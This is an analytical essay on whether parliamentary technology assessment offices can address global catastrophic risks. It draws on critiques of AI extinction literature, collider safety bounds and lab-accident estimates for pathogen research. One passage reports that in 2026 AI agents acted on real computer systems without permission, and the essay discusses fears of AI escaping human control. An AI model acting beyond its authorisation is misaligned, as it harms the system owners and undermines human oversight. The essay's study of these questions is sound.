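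Assessors would then use research and public debate to build an image of the future attractive and credible enough to make people work for it, while keeping in view an image of catastrophe repulsive and credible enough to make people prevent it. This seems contradictory, because a warning that leads people to prevent a catastrophe turns out to be false. Dupuy and Grinbaum reply that the catastrophe must remain part of the future with a "vanishing, but non-zero weight", which they say is not a probability. Their example is Sir John Stevens, London's police chief, who said in 2004 that some terrorist attack would inevitably get through and that his job was to make sure it did not.

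The assessment has to be "ongoing" because the assessors belong to the society they describe, and each forecast changes that society. It is "normative" partly because people judge a gamble by how it turns out. A drunk driver who kills a child at a crossing is judged more harshly than one who skids over the same crossing when it is empty, though both made the same decision. Similarly, later generations will judge present choices about technology by results that nobody can see yet. Assessors therefore have to keep revising their standards along with their forecasts.

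A weight that is not a probability is hard to use, because a government cannot work out from it whether to spend a million or a billion on prevention. Stevens's remark also makes sense without a new theory of time. If there are enough attempted attacks, one will probably succeed, and the police should still try to stop each of them. The sensible advice that remains is to describe the danger so that people can picture it and to come back to it regularly. Coming back regularly is easier for a permanent team than for an office that publishes a note and moves on, although an office could update its old notes. Disbelief is harder to deal with, because specialists may overcome their own but would be writing for the same ministers, who might still not believe the danger is real.

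### Why warnings find few supporters

Wiener (2016), in *The tragedy of the uncommons*, explains the neglect of rare disasters by comparing them with the tragedy of the commons. Fishermen who share a lake each gain by catching more, until few fish are left. Societies can overcome such problems because they learn from experience and agree on rules. But they may never experience a rare global catastrophe, which Wiener calls an "uncommons" risk, or may not survive one to learn from it. He regards this inability to learn, more than uncertainty, as the best reason for taking precautions.

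Wiener names several causes of the neglect of catastrophic risk. One is the unavailability heuristic. People judge how likely something is partly by how easily they can recall an example, so a disaster without examples seems unlikely. Another is mass numbing, which means that people's concern does not keep pace with the number of victims. A third is underdeterrence. Liability gives companies too little incentive to prevent a catastrophe, because no company could pay compensation for a ruined civilisation and there might be no court left to order it.

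Short terms of office make the problem worse. Rendall (2022) argues in *Nuclear war as a predictable surprise* that a catastrophe is inevitable in the long run if nobody acts, yet each government and generation may fail to deal with it. Suppose the chance of nuclear war is 1 per cent a year. Over a five-year parliament, the chance is just under 5 per cent (1 − 0.99⁵), so a government that ignores the danger will probably see no war during its term. Over a century, the chance is about 63 per cent.

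The public often worries more than experts do about vivid and familiar dangers. Wiener thinks it worries less than they do about rare catastrophes. If so, an office that takes its topics from elected members will get too few requests for work on such catastrophes, because members have good reason to share their voters' priorities. POST partly corrects for this by consulting experts in its horizon scans. Wiener's argument gives some support to a specialised body, which could take its topics directly from experts.

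Bechmann and Gloede give reasons to doubt that this would be enough. They distinguish recognising a problem from acknowledging that it calls for action, and they expect the politics to be harder than the science. Politicians tend to take up an issue when it is already hurting people, when someone important raises it or when it promises them some success. A future catastrophe has no victims yet to complain. Even known damage did not guarantee action. By 1991 people already knew that forests were dying, but many experts still thought that governments were doing too little. Governments also get little credit for heeding a warning, because if they prevent the disaster, voters cannot tell whether the warning was correct or a false alarm. On this view, better science will achieve little unless people with power inside the political system take up the warning.

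This counts against moving the work away from parliament. Bechmann and Gloede would rather have politicians and scientists do the analysis together, as they do in the Bundestag's commissions of inquiry, because politicians who helped produce a warning are more likely to defend it. They doubt that a legal duty to consider early warnings would help if the task went to a ministry, where officials face the same pressures and could quietly drop the subject. They would also involve the public at every stage, although that may not help much if Wiener is right that the public worries less than the experts. TAB already works with rapporteurs from the parties, while a new institute of specialists would have to build such connections from scratch.

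### Obstacles in the way offices work

The stronger case for a specialised body comes from the conditions the offices work under, though some of these matter less than they seem to. One condition is that their clients are national. A technology that would save 2,000 lives but has a 1 in a million risk of killing everyone would cause an expected 8,000 deaths worldwide. If the UK Parliament counts only the country's roughly 70 million people, the expected loss falls to 70 deaths. If the people saved also live in the UK, the technology passes easily.

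An office can reduce this problem by reporting the worldwide figure beside the national one. A government that ignores the worldwide figure could just as easily ignore a specialised body that it funds. An international client would help more than specialised staff. People not yet born, like foreigners, cannot vote on a government's budget, so a body that worked mainly for future generations could easily lose its funding, as the OTA did.

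Short deadlines are a better argument. By the time a POST fellow knows a subject well, the fellowship is over. A specialist could spend years on engineered pathogens and use what she had learned in the next study. Extra money would help an ordinary office too, but its staff would still have to cover everything from gene editing to the clock change. Thirteen weeks is long enough for a brief check for catastrophic risk, but the detailed analysis afterwards needs people who already know the field.

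Assessment offices usually study one technology at a time, but they don't have to. TAB's blackout study started from a failure instead of a technology, and other offices could commission similar studies. Trade-offs between risks are harder to handle. Wiener warns that precautions against one rare catastrophe can make another more likely, and thinks that only careful analysis can avoid this. An author asked about a single technology may well miss the other risk. A team responsible for all catastrophic risks would have more reason to look for it.

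Publication causes the most awkward problem. Outside review and publication improve an office's work on most subjects, but a convincing account of how someone could make a virus deadlier might help someone to do it. An office can publish only the conclusion and leave out the method, which may be enough for a short briefing. But Grunwald considers the point of justifying a forecast to be that everyone can examine the reasons, and leaving out the method prevents this. A specialised body could have a few outside reviewers with security clearance check the details, though most members of parliament would still have to rely on the reviewers' judgement.

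## The case against letting catastrophe set the priorities

A government that funded a specialised body would still have to decide how much attention catastrophes deserve, and some critics within technology assessment think they already get too much. These critics object to assessors choosing what to study first based on the risk of global catastrophe. They think the warnings rest on weak reasoning, reflect the values of a small group and distract from harms that people already suffer, though they seldom claim that such a catastrophe is impossible. Most of their examples come from AI and nanotechnology. The objections apply less well to nuclear war, because nuclear weapons already exist.

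### The Karlsruhe review

Grunwald heads both TAB and the Institute for Technology Assessment and Systems Analysis (ITAS) in Karlsruhe, where researchers have studied the fear that AI could escape human control. In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) asked which unstated assumptions make this outcome seem plausible. Much of the debate takes place in blogs, books and commentaries, but they studied only peer-reviewed papers, where they expected to find better arguments.

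On 27 September 2024 they searched two large academic databases, Scopus and Web of Science, for papers that combined AI with phrases such as "existential risk" or "human extinction", or that mentioned uncontrollable or rogue AI. They got 233 results, including 45 duplicates. They read the abstracts of the remaining 188 and kept 110 papers for close reading, then dropped 29 that did not fit their criteria (a paper had to be in English and mainly about existential risk). At least two of the three researchers read each of the final 81, with these questions in mind:

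1. How do the authors define AI, link it to existential risk and understand risk itself?
2. How do they treat time, probability and plausibility?
3. Which material, institutional, economic and social conditions do they discuss?

Many of the papers define AI by comparing it with people, and cite the Turing test or victories at chess and Go. Bareis and colleagues object that success in a game or a benchmark (a standard test for AI systems) is poor evidence of general ability. A considerable share of the papers describe the dangerous kind of AI as conscious, sentient or self-aware. These papers tend to assume that machines will acquire such qualities as algorithms improve, an assumption that many philosophers and neuroscientists dispute. They also switch from discussing AI to discussing artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can match people at most mental work, without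 clearly defining AGI.

Authors in the sample very often calculate probabilities and dates. One argues that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100 at the latest, and another puts the chance of AGI within the next few years at 5 per cent. Bareis and colleagues think such figures make their authors look like experts who can calculate the future, and imply that somebody must act. Other papers predict a sudden loss of control, which suggests there is very little time left. The philosopher David Thorstad, one of the few dissenters in the sample, argues that forecasts of runaway machine intelligence ignore physical limits and the falling productivity of research.

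The most striking finding, on the third question, was that almost no paper discussed the money, chips, data centres and politics that AI depends on. Most treated AI as an independent agent whose abilities keep growing.

Bareis and colleagues conclude that these futures are closer to "wishful worries" than to plausible trajectories that policymakers must prioritise. They take the phrase from David Brock, who defined such worries as "problems that it would be nice to have", in contrast to the real miseries of the present. They would rather examine how AI is built into society now, including who owns it, and they offer a checklist for judging claims about catastrophe, which is shortened below.

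| What to examine | Questions to ask |
|---|---|
| The definition of AI | Does the evidence of progress come from games and benchmarks? Does the author equate human abilities with those of machines? Which metaphors appear? |
| Speculative assumptions | Does the argument depend on consciousness or a similar quality? Does it switch from AI to AGI, and by what criteria? What would prove that AGI exists and that people have lost control? Does the author treat this as inevitable? |
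| Forecasts | Does the author expect linear, exponential or contingent growth? Does the author present the risk as something people can calculate? Does the language suggest a sudden break? |
| Social and material conditions | Does the argument deal with economics, ownership, infrastructure and regulation, or only with theory and models? |
| The speaker | Does the author or the author's organisation gain from drawing attention to AI? |

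The review reports what authors have written, which may differ from what most experts believe. To find out what experts believe, the same project planned a Delphi survey, according to its web page, ITAS's *Uncontrollable artificial intelligence*. In a Delphi survey, experts typically answer questions in several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing a summary of everyone's views. The researchers also planned interviews to interpret the results for Germany. The project was due to end in 2025, but the publications on its page include no Delphi results.

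### What the review can support

Bareis and colleagues say that "many" or "few" papers have a given fault without giving numbers, so a reader cannot tell how common each fault is. Their sample also leaves out work that the two databases do not index. They acknowledge this limit and suspect that many critics of existential risk publish elsewhere. Many of its defenders probably do too, and their best-known arguments appear in books. Peer review was a weak guarantee of careful argument in this sample, but the study cannot establish that arguments outside it are equally weak.

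A bad argument can also have a true conclusion. Failing to mention chip factories leaves a gap in an author's reasoning but doesn't make the predicted outcome any less likely. The missing conditions could even make it more likely, since heavy investment may speed AI up. Also, not every paper in the sample relies on consciousness. One, which Bareis and colleagues quote, says that a dangerous system would presumably need to surpass people in areas such as planning, persuasion and hacking. Researchers can test for those abilities without settling what a mind is.

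The search was also done before leading AI developers disclosed, during 2026, that their agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) had acted on real computer systems without permission. These incidents show that a developer can lose control of a system, in a limited sense, even if the system is neither conscious nor an AGI. That makes it harder to call every concern about control speculative. The incidents do not show that an agent could hold out against people determined to stop it, or that such failures could grow into a global catastrophe. Nor are they enough to estimate the probability of one, partly because the public hears only about incidents that somebody detected and disclosed. The critics can reasonably add that the damage agents can do depends partly on how a company tests them and what it connects them to, which are the kinds of conditions Bareis and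 colleagues want people to study.

### Nordmann's objection to "if and then"

Bareis and colleagues draw on an older criticism by the philosopher Alfred Nordmann. In *If and Then*, Nordmann (2007) criticized ethicists for debating nanotechnology and human enhancement as though radically enhanced people were about to arrive. They start with something that might become possible, drop the "if" partway through, and end with a consequence that needs attention now.

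Nordmann gives immortality as an example. If scientists could ever stop people from ageing, society would have to ask whether withholding the treatment was like murder. He does not dispute this, but it easily turns into the claim that anyone who doubts the research today is complicit in murder, however unlikely the research is to succeed.

Trends can have the same effect. Around 2006, paralysed patients could use a brain–computer interface to spell out words at 40 bits a minute, up from 2 bits a minute in 2002. The draft minutes of a workshop noted that the devices might match natural speech by 2020 if progress continued at a similar rate. Nordmann replied that nobody had shown that controlling a device by concentrating was an early stage of transmitting thoughts. If it is not, the gains in spelling speed cannot be extrapolated to natural speech.

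Nordmann accepts concern about the distant future when the evidence comes first. He says the public and politicians took care to establish that global warming was real, or at least highly plausible, before they looked for ways to slow it. The forecast did not depend on any new scientific breakthrough.

Nordmann complains that "if and then" arguments depend on credulity, waste scarce ethical concern, and require people to judge improvements to human nature from a standpoint that nobody can occupy. The third complaint hardly applies to catastrophes, because people understand well enough what it would mean for everyone to die. The second had the most influence on later debate. Grunwald recounts how Nordmann and Arie Rip complained in 2009 that ethicists were too busy with devices that read thoughts to notice gradual developments that mattered more.

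Nordmann and Price take nearly opposite positions on the burden of proof. In 2006, Bostrom wrote that assuming AI was impossible or thousands of years away was at least as unwarranted as assuming the opposite, and that people should therefore consider that intelligent machines might exist within 50 years. Nordmann objected that this turned a lack of certainty into a reason for concern. He would require people who give a warning to produce evidence for it, as climate scientists had to, whereas Price puts the heavier burden on those who dismiss the warning.

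Nordmann and Bostrom disagree partly because they use different examples. If ethicists ignore human enhancement until it arrives, they can still debate it afterwards. Nordmann notes approvingly that some ethicists waited for a real problem with nanotechnology and found one in the toxicity of nanoparticles. Waiting is much riskier with a technology that might kill everyone. AI has also advanced so quickly since 2007 that Bostrom's request to consider that possibility now looks modest.

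Nordmann offers a test that an assessor could use. He thinks one can recognise a reasonable extrapolation without judging the predicted future, for example by checking whether the vision underlies research that somebody is already funding. On this test AGI deserves attention, because companies now spend enormous sums openly trying to build it. So does research that makes pathogens spread more easily, while self-replicating nanomachines would qualify only if somebody were funding work towards them. The test would miss accidental discoveries and secret programmes. Nordmann would also want the assessor to ask what problem the vision is meant to solve, and why anyone should accept it, before working out its distant consequences.

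### Whose values decide what counts as a catastrophe

Even a well-supported warning requires a judgement about what would be lost. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024) argues that researchers on existential risk have mostly made this judgement according to a minority's values. The criticism is hard to dismiss as hostility from outsiders, because when the first version was published in 2021, Carla Zoe Cremer was at the Future of Humanity Institute and Luke Kemp was at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk.

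They call the dominant view the "techno-utopian approach" and trace it to a combination of beliefs. Transhumanism is the belief that it would be good for people to become other, enhanced kinds of being. Under total utilitarianism, the best outcome is the one with the most total well-being across everyone who ever lives. Under strong longtermism, people ought to choose, at least in some situations, whatever has the best expected effect on the very distant future.

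An existential risk threatens a "permanent and drastic" loss of humanity's prospects, and what counts as such a loss depends on what one hopes for. In Bostrom's typology, humanity suffers an existential catastrophe if it never reaches technological maturity, roughly the greatest feasible economic productivity and control over nature. Cremer and Kemp point out that under this definition, a billion years of fair and sustainable life without major technological progress would fall into the same category as extinction in a nuclear war. They suspect that most people would find this strange.

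The beliefs also affect priorities. One of the lower estimates in this literature is that 10¹⁶ people could live in the future if humanity stayed on Earth. Reducing the risk of extinction by one in a billion would then save an expected 10 million lives (10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁹), more than almost any ordinary policy would save. With numbers like these, preventing catastrophe takes priority over almost every other goal, a difficulty related to what the philosopher Christian Munthe calls the "black hole" problem.

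Cremer and Kemp offer some evidence that these values are unusual, but it is weak. In one survey, 23.6 per cent of philosophers identified as consequentialists, and only a fraction of those are total utilitarians. In a 2007 survey of a transhumanist association, 90 per cent of the 760 respondents were men. Neither survey measured what the general public thinks about extinction, and Cremer and Kemp call for more research on that. Their evidence about who holds influence is stronger. The main research centres are at a few elite universities, and much of the money comes from very rich donors. Cremer and Kemp reported in 2021 that Open Philanthropy, founded by two billionaires, had granted $196 million for work on potential risks from AI, though not all of it concerned existential risk.

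Critics also worry about "response risk", the chance that measures against a catastrophe do more harm than good. A government that thinks trillions of future lives are at stake might find it easy to justify emergency powers or mass surveillance.

But people can oppose the death of 8 billion people without being transhumanists. An office that counts only people now alive, or reports their deaths separately from any claim about the distant future, can still find some risks too large to ignore. Cremer and Kemp would probably agree, since they describe the study of global catastrophes as vital. They want researchers to separate the question of what could cause extinction from the question of how bad it would be, to state their assumptions openly and to use more democratic procedures. Their recommendations give good reason to doubt a ranking that depends on 10¹⁶ future people. Assessment offices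 could help make the procedures more democratic, because several have already involved citizens in judgements about technology.

### Can an office adopt a priority and stay neutral?

Parliamentary offices depend on the trust of parties that disagree. Suppose POST announced that it would rank possible catastrophes above other topics. A member who cared most about unemployment or discrimination could fairly complain that the office had taken a side, especially if the ranking relied on the values that Cremer and Kemp describe.

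Some scholars reply that technology assessment was never neutral. Delvenne and Parotte (2019), in *Breaking the myth of neutrality*, argue that it is a form of politics and that practitioners should make their political identities explicit. They draw on the political theorist Chantal Mouffe, who sees conflict between opponents as a normal part of democracy. Grunwald has also criticised false neutrality. Grunwald and Frigo (2026), in *Technology Assessment and Ethics of Technology*, return to his 1999 argument that assessment can develop a "normative deficit" when it presents itself as purely descriptive or advisory, because assessors then never justify the values they rely on. *Making the invisible visible* recommends ways to make the values of participants and practitioners explicit.

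None of these works is mainly about catastrophic risk, but their argument applies to it. POST's current criteria for ranking topics already involve a value choice, since they favour whatever will help members do their jobs. Leaving catastrophes out of the ranking is also a value choice, so an office cannot refuse to prioritise them merely by saying it has to be neutral.

This doesn't mean an office should take a side. Nierling and Torgersen ask in *Normativität in der Technikfolgenabschätzung*, their introduction to a collection on values in assessment, whether assessors should stay impartial or take a position when values collide. Delvenne and Parotte expect openness to help assessors tell their supporters from their adversaries and so gain influence. That might work for an independent institute, but it would be dangerous for TAB, where a party that saw the office as an adversary could block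 its topics. An office can be impartial in a more limited way by applying the same published rule to every technology and explaining why. A rule that every study must briefly consider the worst outcome is much easier to defend to a sceptical party than a rule that the worst outcome always comes first.

### Do warnings of catastrophe crowd out present harms?

The critics' most practical claim is that attention is limited. Bareis and colleagues write that resources devoted to one possible future are inevitably taken from another future or a present problem. They worry that talk of catastrophe has already affected policy, and cite a 2023 speech in which Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, referred to a "risk of extinction from AI". But a reference in a speech is not evidence that any present harm got less attention as a result.

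Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim on members of the public in three online experiments in 2024, with 10,800 participants in total. The February experiment had 3,000 participants in the United States, the May experiment had 1,500 in the United States and 1,500 in the United Kingdom, and the June experiment had 4,800 in the United States. Nobody took part in more than one experiment.

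The researchers divided the participants into four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a short introductory text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. The second read about immediate harms and the third about benefits. The control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that style would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be.

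Hoes and Gilardi found that the existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential risk by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. If the headlines had also distracted people from immediate harms, such as bias, misinformation and job losses, ratings for those harms should have fallen compared with the control group.

| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
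|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| Capability | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Impact | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

(A low P value means that chance alone would rarely produce a difference so large. The researchers had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and the adjustment allows for the number of tests.)

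Only one of the seven ratings fell, the perceived impact of immediate harms. The drop came close to the usual threshold for significance, but it did not reappear in the larger third experiment, where participants in all groups also considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones. Hoes and Gilardi reasonably conclude that there is no consistent evidence of distraction. This counts against the simple version of the critics' claim, that people who hear about extinction stop caring about bias or jobs.

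But a participant in the experiments can raise both ratings without giving anything up, whereas TAB already turns away most of the topics it receives, so a long study of engineered pathogens would displace another study. The experiments also measured reactions to a single set of headlines, and years of repeated coverage might have a different effect. They did not track how legislators set agendas or how governments divide research budgets. Hoes qualified the result in a statement from the University of Zurich, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

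A critic could also answer the experiments by arguing that warnings of extinction do little even to build support for preventing it. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that such warnings have not produced sustained public mobilisation over AI, and that concern rises more when people hear about harms closer to their own lives, such as job losses and damage to mental health. Several of them work for organisations that try to influence public debate or policy on AI, and their paper is a preprint, so this is weaker evidence than the Zurich experiments. If they are right, an office that wanted public support for precautions against a catastrophe might do better to talk first about nearer harms that the same precautions would reduce.

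A brief check in each study would take very little away from other topics. But if a full study replaces one that members asked for, somebody has to show that the exchange is worthwhile, and neither the experiments nor the Karlsruhe review can settle whether it is.

### Systemic risk as a link between the two concerns

One way to reduce the competition is to look for studies that address both present and existential harms. In *Does the focus on the existential risks of AI detract from attention to systemic risks?*, a conference abstract from ITAS, Orwat, Staab and Gazos (2026) suggest that analysing systemic risks could connect the two. The EU AI Act's category of systemic risk already includes dangers that others call existential, such as loss of control and attacks with biological weapons. But Orwat and colleagues think current practice traces these dangers to individual companies or users,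 and so neglects harms that arise when many systems and organisations interact.

If hospitals, banks and power companies all came to depend on the same few AI systems, a fault in one system could disrupt all three, much as the loss of electricity does in TAB's blackout study. An office would have good reason to examine that dependence to protect present users, and its work would also help anyone asking whether a much larger failure was possible. The office could do this work without prior agreement on the probability of extinction or the value of future people.

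The link to existential risk is easiest to see for safety, security and the environment. Orwat and colleagues leave open whether harm to fundamental rights and democracy is also linked to it. They still want researchers to study such harm as potentially catastrophic, because it could accumulate gradually without any single disaster. This stretches the meaning of "catastrophic", since a country could lose its democracy without a large share of humanity dying. But a worldwide and permanent loss of democracy could be existential, and an office that looked only for sudden mass death would miss it.

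## Can the probability of a catastrophe be estimated well enough to use?

The three camps disagree about whether assessors can produce a useful probability. Price thinks a rough one is enough. He points out that risk managers usually work with imprecise and contested figures, that NASA's engineers also lacked large statistical trials, and that nobody can wait for better figures when doing nothing is itself one of the options. People who would leave the work to specialists doubt that an ordinary office can produce even a rough figure, and Hansson doubts that anyone can while the danger is poorly defined. Bareis and colleagues think the figures can do harm by making guesses look like expertise.

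Researchers have estimated the probability of a catastrophe in very different ways. Physicists derived limits on the danger from particle colliders, biologists counted laboratory accidents, and AI researchers have mostly surveyed each other about the risk.

### Colliders and the survival of the Moon

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory was about to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), built to smash gold nuclei together. Some people feared that it would make a black hole. According to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), the physicist Frank Wilczek tried to reassure them but set off a second scare by discussing strangelets. A strangelet is a hypothetical lump of "strange matter" that might convert ordinary matter into more of itself until it consumed the Earth. Wilczek called such a disaster "not plausible", but the press publicized it.

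He and three colleagues then reviewed the danger. *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* (Jaffe, Busza and colleagues) argued that a disaster would require strange matter to be stable in bulk, small lumps of it to last long enough to be dangerous, the collider to be able to make those lumps, and the lumps to carry a negative charge. The reviewers thought each of these unlikely and considered the theoretical case against a disaster sufficient.

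Physicists also had a natural experiment. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have been hitting the Moon for billions of years without turning it into strange matter. RHIC would produce about 200 billion gold collisions in ten years. By comparing the two sets of collisions, physicists can work out the largest risk consistent with the Moon's survival. The true risk may be far lower, and is zero if current theory is right.

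The bound depends on assumptions about strangelets that nobody can check. A strangelet made on the Moon would be moving fast and might break up before it did any harm, whereas one made at RHIC could be almost at rest. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz tried to avoid this problem by considering cosmic rays that collide with each other in space. Any dangerous strangelets would eventually fall into stars and destroy them, so the small number of exploding stars limits how many of these strangelets there can be.

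Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, multiplied these bounds by the world's population, then about 6 billion. The table gives this product for each bound on the probability of a rapid destruction of the Earth during RHIC's ten years of operation.

| Evidence | Upper bound on the risk | Expected deaths at the bound |
|---|---|---|
| Moon, least cautious assumptions | 2 in 100 billion | 0.12 |
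| Exploding stars, main result | 2 in 100 million | 120 |
| Moon, more cautious assumptions | 2 in a million | 12,000 |
| Moon, most cautious assumptions | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |

Kent thought the second bound was not enough reassurance on its own, because nobody would have approved RHIC if it were certain to kill 120 people. The bound also does not support the claim by Dar and his colleagues that RHIC could safely run for 500 million years. A bound of 2 in 100 million over ten years is 2 in a billion per year, which adds up to 1 over 500 million years, so it is consistent with a high probability of destroying the Earth in that time. The first version of the Brookhaven review made a similar mistake when it said that bounds as weak as about 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent's criticism, the reviewers removed such remarks and declined to say what bound would be acceptable.

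Kent looked for a standard in radiation policy. British rules for nuclear waste limited the risk of an event that would kill about five people to one in a million per year. For an event that would kill 6 billion people, the same expected number of deaths gives a limit of about 10⁻¹⁵ per year. The exploding-star bound is roughly two million times higher. Some people at CERN and Brookhaven discussed a looser test, under which an artificial risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural risk of extinction by an asteroid, about 10⁻⁹ per year. The exploding-star bound narrowly fails this test too. Kent also disliked the test's reasoning, since an industry that killed 10,000 bystanders a year could not justify those deaths on the grounds that everyone dies of something. He accepted that an experiment's benefits might justify some risk, but thought its supporters should then say so instead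 of calling the risk negligible.

None of this shows that RHIC was dangerous. Kent left open whether the theoretical arguments were enough by themselves. He is most persuasive when he argues that people, including experts with no stake in an experiment, should agree on an acceptable bound on its risk well before it begins.

CERN's management commissioned another review before the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) started. Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, calculated that over 3 × 10²² cosmic rays with at least the LHC's collision energy had struck the Earth, the equivalent of about 100,000 complete LHC programmes. Speed was again a problem for the comparison. Physicists expected any black holes made at the LHC to evaporate through a process that Stephen Hawking had predicted but nobody had observed. If Hawking was wrong, an uncharged black hole made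 by a cosmic ray might fly straight through the Earth, while a slower one made at the LHC might stay. Ellis and colleagues replied that white dwarfs and neutron stars are dense enough to stop even the fast black holes, and that these stars still exist.

They found "no conceivable danger" and gave no probability. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that one of them, Michelangelo Mangano, mentioned a figure below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk. The obvious objection is that a mistake somewhere in the reasoning must be much more likely than that.

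### When the safety argument is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out what follows from this objection. Let X mean that the catastrophe happens and A that the safety argument is sound. The argument is either sound or not, so

P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A)

The chance of two things both being true is the chance of one multiplied by the chance of the other given the first. Writing P(X|A) for the probability of X given A, this becomes

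P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

A safety review supplies only P(X|A). Suppose that this is one in a billion, that the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being unsound, and that an unsound argument would leave a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe. Then

P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻⁶

The probability is about one in a million, a thousand times the reviewers' figure of 10⁻⁹. With 8 billion people alive, the expected loss rises from 8 deaths to about 8,000, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the reviewers made a mistake. If they had written 10⁻⁴⁰, the expected loss would have fallen by only 0.1%. A lower estimate therefore barely reduces the expected loss unless the argument behind it is also more reliable.

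The guess that an argument has a one in a thousand chance of being wrong can be checked against error rates in other work. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospital staff get between 1 and 2 per cent of drug doses wrong, even though lives depend on them. These comparisons are rough, since a collider review gets far more attention than most papers. But the exploding-star calculation has about 30 steps, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of error in each would add up to about 0.3 per cent.

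An argument can fail in its theory, its model or its calculations:

- Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old because the physics of his day did not include radioactivity, which heats the Earth (a failure of theory).
- The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 understood the theory but left one reaction out of their model. They expected 4 to 8 megatons and got 15.
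- NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones, which is a calculation error.

The collider arguments also had a gap. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, pointed out that people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so the Earth's survival is weak evidence that such disasters are rare. They used the ages of planets and stars to correct for this, and calculated a limit of 10⁻¹² per year for accelerators. Kent, in *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*, replied that the correction contained a fundamental error. If disasters strike at a constant rate, a planet that forms late is just as likely to survive its first few billion years as one that forms early, so the Earth's late formation is not evidence about the rate. His objection is weaker for a disaster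 that would stop planets from forming at all, such as a collapse of the vacuum, and the longer version of Tegmark and Bostrom's paper relies on the formation date mainly for that case.

The formula has a weak point too, which is P(X|not A), the probability of a disaster if the safety argument is flawed. A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion, so finding a flaw does not make a disaster likely. Ord and colleagues calculated that if society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC, and the safety argument had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, P(X|not A) would have to be below 0.15 per cent. They thought it overbold to assume so low a figure without an argument, but they had no argument for a higher one and admitted that we have very little idea what the value is.

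They answered some other objections better. Additional uncertainty could in principle lower a probability, but one in a billion is already so close to zero that it can hardly fall further. The formula also doesn't imply that people should never drop a pencil, because with no plausible mechanism, *not* dropping it seems just as likely to end the world. The formula applies to their own paper too, but if there is only a 10 per cent chance that they are right to change one in a billion to one in a million, the combined estimate is still about one in ten million.

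Independent arguments reduce the problem. The physicists who studied black holes at the LHC gave three arguments: that black holes decay, that stable ones would keep an electric charge and stop inside the Earth, and that dense stars have survived. A disaster would require all three to fail. If each had a one in a thousand chance of failing and they were independent, the chance of all three failing would be one in a billion. But the arguments share some physics, so the real chance must be higher.

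### Counting laboratory accidents

The probability of a catastrophe ought to be easier to estimate for pathogen research, because there are records of laboratory accidents. The dispute began with experiments that made H5N1 bird flu spread more easily between mammals, an example of gain-of-function research, in which scientists give an organism a new or stronger property. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* describes how, in January 2012, 39 researchers agreed to a 60-day pause that lasted a year.

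Lipsitch and Galvani (2014), in *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, argued that even a moderate programme of such experiments would pose substantial risks to human life under optimistic assumptions. Later that year, Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby estimated a 0.01 to 0.1 per cent chance per laboratory per year of causing a pandemic that would kill between 2 million and 1.4 billion people. Ron Fouchier, who had led one of the H5N1 experiments, replied that the accident they feared should happen in his laboratory less than once every 33 billion years. That is a probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹¹ per year, millions of times lower than Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate. *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis, discusses both estimates.

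Yet the basic sum is the same for both sides:

chance of a pandemic = chance that a worker is infected × chance that the infection spreads out of control

The largest disagreement is over which laboratories' accidents to count. *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* reports 11 laboratory infections with dangerous agents in the United States from 2004 to 2010, or about 1.6 a year. Dividing that annual figure by the country's 1,362 high-containment laboratories gives roughly 0.1 per cent per laboratory per year, and dividing it by the 10,639 people with approved access gives about 0.015 per cent per worker per year. Both denominators are imperfect because many of those laboratories may never have handled the agents in question. Lipsitch and Inglesby used a rate drawn from American laboratories as a group. Fouchier thought that rate was irrelevant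 to a laboratory with extra precautions, such as vaccinated staff and quarantine for anyone exposed.

The records are even less informative about the second factor. None of the 11 infections spread to another person, but with so few cases this is consistent with a chance of spreading as high as 24 per cent (0.76¹¹ is about 0.05). Some of the agents also hardly ever pass between people, so the records are a poor guide to how a flu virus that somebody has made more contagious would spread. Lipsitch and Inglesby's highest estimate of the number of deaths is 700 times their lowest.

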